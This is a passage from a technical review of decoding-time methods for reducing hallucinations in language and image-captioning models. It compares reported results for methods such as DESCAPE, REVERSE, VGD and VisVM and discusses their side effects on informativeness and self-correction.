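Every score rose, but much of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge. Chang and colleagues don't report how well the larger models did alone, so it is unclear whether steering the small model works better than asking the large one. A falsehood to which both models assign the same probability has a ratio of 1 and would probably pass.

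With Llama 2, monitoring took 5.7 times as long per token as greedy decoding. Rival methods that sampled or revised whole answers took 9 to 16 times as long.

### Avoiding risky words before they appear

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, need no second model. They looked for the layers that a model relies on to recall facts, by switching off parts of seven neighbouring layers at a time and measuring how far the probability of a right answer fell. For a candidate token v, their signal is

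δ(v) = ln p(v) − ln p_off(v)

where p_off is the token's probability with the most important group switched off. A δ of 3 means that switching it off makes the token about 20 times less likely.

Names and numbers tend to have a high δ, while words such as "of" have a δ near zero. But extremely high values are more common on false tokens than on true ones. The method, called DESCAPE, therefore rewards moderate values and penalises extreme ones:

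score = ln p(v) − 0.5 × max(0, δ − 3) + (0.3 if δ is at least 0.5 but below 3)

A small probe estimates δ, which avoids running the model twice. The system keeps five unfinished answers going at once and compares 12 possible next tokens for each.

Suppose "physics" has a probability of 0.6 and a δ of 5, while "chemistry" has a probability of 0.4 and a δ of 2. The penalty multiplies the probability of "physics" by 0.37, giving 0.22, and the bonus multiplies that of "chemistry" by 1.35, giving 0.54. "Chemistry" therefore takes the lead before the answer contains any error.

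The results are less consistent than Monitoring Decoding's. The last column is the share of claims in short biographies that a source supports.

| Model | TruthfulQA, truthful | TruthfulQA, informative | Biography claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 → 62.0 | 69.9 → 78.2 | 47.1 → 67.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 → 67.6 | 62.3 → 65.3 | 47.0 → 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 → 66.4 | 60.9 → 62.8 | 40.7 → 40.8 |

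Ryu and colleagues emphasise a TruthfulQA score that combines the first two columns. Llama's score rose from 44.4 to 48.5 only because its answers became more informative, and slightly fewer of them were truthful. The large gain on biographies appeared in only one model.

The role of δ is uncertain too. When the researchers calculated δ exactly instead of estimating it, the combined score was lower on all three models, and the share of truthful answers from Mistral fell to 60.2%, lower than with greedy decoding. If the signal worked for the reason they give, the exact δ should have done at least as well as the estimate.

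DESCAPE adds only about 10% to the time per token.

### Going back after an error

A system can also let an error appear, delete it and try again. Ewe does this with whole sentences that fail a check against web search results. Some image-captioning systems do it with single phrases, using vision-language models, which write text about an image.

In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to write one hidden marker after a phrase that the image supports and another after a phrase that it doesn't. When the probability of the second marker passes a threshold, their system, REVERSE, goes back to the last supported phrase and samples again with more randomness. If several attempts fail, it goes back to the last sentence boundary. If attempts from there also fail, it returns the caption with a warning.

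Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, do not change the captioning model itself. Each time the model names an object, their system, VGD, applies a linear probe to 2,051 numbers to estimate the risk of hallucination. About half of these numbers measure the model's attention to the image, and nearly all the rest measure its attention to the marker at the start of its input. The probe has an AUC of 0.935. If the estimated risk is high, VGD deletes the name, blocks that word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue.

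On a test of 4,500 images, 85% of captions needed no rollback, and the average caption took 1.61 times as long as with greedy decoding. The results depended heavily on the detector's quality. When Yang and colleagues used the full probe to trigger rollbacks, the share of named objects that were absent from the image fell from 7.8% to 4.4%, but when they used only the model's own confidence, it rose to 8.5%.

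*Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) describes a rollback method for translating computer programs. The method saves a prefix only if some continuation would pass every check, and returns to a saved prefix when a check fails. The saving rule excludes bad prefixes, so it would have no effect under the final-text standard, where no prefix is bad.

An undetected error can also make the detector less accurate. *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026) found this problem in models that fill in many positions at once and can erase their own tokens. Wrong tokens distorted the context used to check the others, which led to mistakes about what to erase.

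### A forecast against a score for the present sentence

Image captioning also provides the most direct test of whether steering should look ahead. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension*, had a model write captions one sentence at a time, choosing each sentence from six candidates. In one version, the system chose the sentence with the best score from CLIP, an existing model that measures how well a text matches an image. In the other, it used VisVM, a value model trained to predict the CLIP scores of the present sentence and later ones together. If r(y) is the CLIP score of sentence y and y′ is the next sentence, training pushes the two sides of this equation together:

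V(y) = r(y) + 0.9 × V(y′)

The captioning model wrote the training captions itself, so V predicts what that model would write without steering. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object.

| Captioning model | Greedy decoding | Present sentence only (CLIP) | Forecast (VisVM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next 7B | 32.4 | 28.4 | 26.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 35.0 | 29.4 | 27.0 |
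| Qwen2-VL 7B | 30.8 | 27.3 | 24.5 |

Scoring the current sentence removed 3.5 to 5.6 points, and forecasting removed another 2.2 to 2.8. Each figure comes from 500 captions, so 2.2 points is only 11 captions and could be due to chance. But forecasting did better on all three models, and its captions also mentioned more of the objects that were there.

A smaller experiment used each score to choose from the same six opening sentences, then wrote the rest with greedy decoding. The rates were 31.6% with CLIP and 30.9% with VisVM, a gap of three or four captions. Using a forecast only once therefore made little or no measurable difference, and most of the benefit seems to come from repeating the choice at every sentence.

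A true sentence can get a low forecast score because errors tend to follow it. In one example, CLIP gave a higher score to an accurate opening about an intersection with traffic lights, but the caption then got the colour of some lights wrong. VisVM gave a higher score to an opening about the rain, and the caption that followed had fewer errors.

Deria, Dukre and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment*, made the search cheaper by splitting it into two stages. Their system, ViMaR, first writes 30 complete captions and picks the one with the highest value. It then looks for weakly supported or missing details and searches for better sentences only there. They report these results for LLaVA-Next:

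| Method | Captions with an absent object | Seconds per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 32.4% | 62 |
| Present sentence only (CLIP) | 28.4% | 286 |
| Forecast (VisVM) | 26.2% | 462 |
| Two stages (ViMaR) | 23.1% | 108 |

The last row is hard to compare with the others. Deria and colleagues may have copied the first three rates from Wang and colleagues, because the figures are identical even though the two papers name different sets of images. They also changed the reward and used more training data, including captions written by people. Their printed reward formula gives higher rewards to worse matches once the CLIP score falls below a threshold, which is probably a sign error. ViMaR's first stage scores complete captions, so the method's success isn't clear evidence that scoring unfinished text helps.

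### Openings that later words would have rescued

Steering could suppress "She discovered radioactivity" before the model can add "people often say". So far this is only an argument. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Ryu and colleagues report separate results for negated, attributed or hedged sentences, and the main measures for captions count objects.

Monitoring Decoding has some protection against this risk. The larger model's probability for a token is the total probability of every continuation that starts with that token, including those that later attribute the claim. If the larger model often begins a sentence this way and then adds an attribution, the opening will score well. The penalty in DESCAPE lacks this protection because it depends only on δ for the candidate token.

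VGD might delete accurate denials, because it checks whether the image supports each object name and its published procedure has no test for the word "no". If "there is no dog" is accurate, for example, the image won't support "dog". Captions do contain denials, such as "no visible landing gear" in a VisVM caption about an aeroplane.

FreshQA, one of the tests that Ryu and colleagues used, is more relevant to the problem. Their prompt tells the model to point out and correct any false premise in a question, which may require it to mention a falsehood in order to deny it. But they don't give separate results for questions with false premises.

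The paper gives one useful example, about what Paul Revere shouted on his midnight ride. The greedy answer mentioned "The British are coming" and then explained that this phrase, though often attributed to Revere, came from a poem. With steering, the answer left out the misconception and suggested "The regulars are coming out", which matches the reference answer. Steering improved this answer, but one example can't show how often that happens.

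Steering can make right answers wrong. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, Ryu and colleagues compared DESCAPE with beam search, which continues the most probable unfinished answers without adjusting for δ. Their percentages are consistent with a set of 300 questions, of which beam search answered 104 correctly and DESCAPE 107. DESCAPE got 16 of those 104 wrong but correctly answered 19 that beam search had missed. The researchers don't report whether any of the 16 wrong answers had lost a qualification or an attribution.

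### Short and vague answers

A model can make fewer false claims simply by making fewer claims. Researchers have measured this side effect well in image captions, by checking how many of the objects in each image the caption mentions. The figures below are for LLaVA-1.5 7B. OWL is a rival method that adjusts the model's attention, and the word counts come from a separate set of images.

| Method | Named objects that are absent | Objects covered | Words per caption |
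|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.8% | 51.0% | 101 |
| OWL | 4.4% | 34.9% | 69 |
| REVERSE, lenient threshold | 6.0% | 52.2% | – |
| REVERSE, strict threshold | 4.0% | 26.9% | – |
| VGD, lenient threshold | 4.4% | 50.8% | 102 |
| VGD, strict threshold | 2.8% | 38.2% | 105 |

The lenient thresholds removed almost no content here, while the strict ones removed much of it. With VGD's strict threshold, captions were slightly longer than before but covered a quarter fewer objects, so captions can lose information without getting shorter. The loss also depends on the model. On Qwen2-VL, even VGD's lenient threshold cut coverage from 68.4% to 55.6%.

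In the most extreme case, OWL produced 174 empty captions for 4,500 images. VGD produced none at its lenient threshold.

The text methods show little sign of this problem. With Monitoring Decoding, the share of informative answers on TruthfulQA changed by −1.2 to +3.5 points. DESCAPE made answers more informative, and sometimes much longer. On NQ, a set of short factual questions, Llama's average answer grew from 12 tokens to 44, although the prompt asked for a short phrase or name. At 10% more time per token, such an answer would take about four times as long to write. Refusals on the multi-step questions rose from 0.3% to 1.7%, or only about four more in 300.

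### Fewer errors, but perhaps fewer corrections

It would be a problem if steering made a model less likely to correct the errors it still makes. A fall in the number of corrections wouldn't be a concern by itself, because a model that makes fewer errors has less to correct. None of the methods comes with a measurement of that likelihood, and there are arguments both ways on whether steering lowers it.

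REVERSE gives some reason for concern because each false example in its training data stops immediately after the false phrase, so those examples never include a correction. VGD blocks the name of a deleted object. If the block lasts beyond the rewritten phrase, a later sentence couldn't use the name even to say that the object isn't there.

Monitoring Decoding might encourage corrections. In Yang and Jia's birthplace test, the larger Llama retracted 53% of its wrong answers and the smaller one 26%. If the larger model monitored the smaller one and both retracted at those rates, the ratio of the larger model's probability to the smaller one's would be about 2 for starting a correction and about 0.64 for moving on without one. The monitor would accept the correction and, with a high enough threshold, reject text that moved on without it.

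The benchmark answers leave little room for the model to correct itself. Ryu and colleagues asked for a short phrase or a single sentence in every test except the biographies, which were three to five sentences long. Worked solutions to mathematics problems leave more room, but Chang and colleagues don't count how often the model corrected itself in them.

Corrections do sometimes appear in the output. Asked which country in Northern Europe had the best school test results since 2015, a rival method in Ryu and colleagues' comparison began with Finland and then explained that Estonia had overtaken it. The treatment of such an answer depends on the test:

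- On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, Chang and colleagues accept a response if the right answer appears anywhere in it. A wrong answer followed by the right one passes, even without a retraction.
- The strict version of FreshQA rejects an answer with any invented information, much like the every-statement standard. The relaxed version accepts minor errors if the main answer is right. With DESCAPE, Llama's strict score fell from 30.0 to 29.2 while its relaxed score rose from 33.0 to 33.2.
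- The caption measures count every mention of an absent object, so a later retraction would earn nothing.

Researchers could check whether steering discourages corrections by repeating Yang and Jia's test with steering and comparing the retraction rates. The result could change how a method is judged. Suppose a model makes 40 false claims without steering and retracts 26% of them, leaving about 30. If steering cuts the false claims to 30 but stops all retractions, 30 still remain. Steering would then reduce errors by a quarter under the every-statement standard, with no improvement under the final-text standard.
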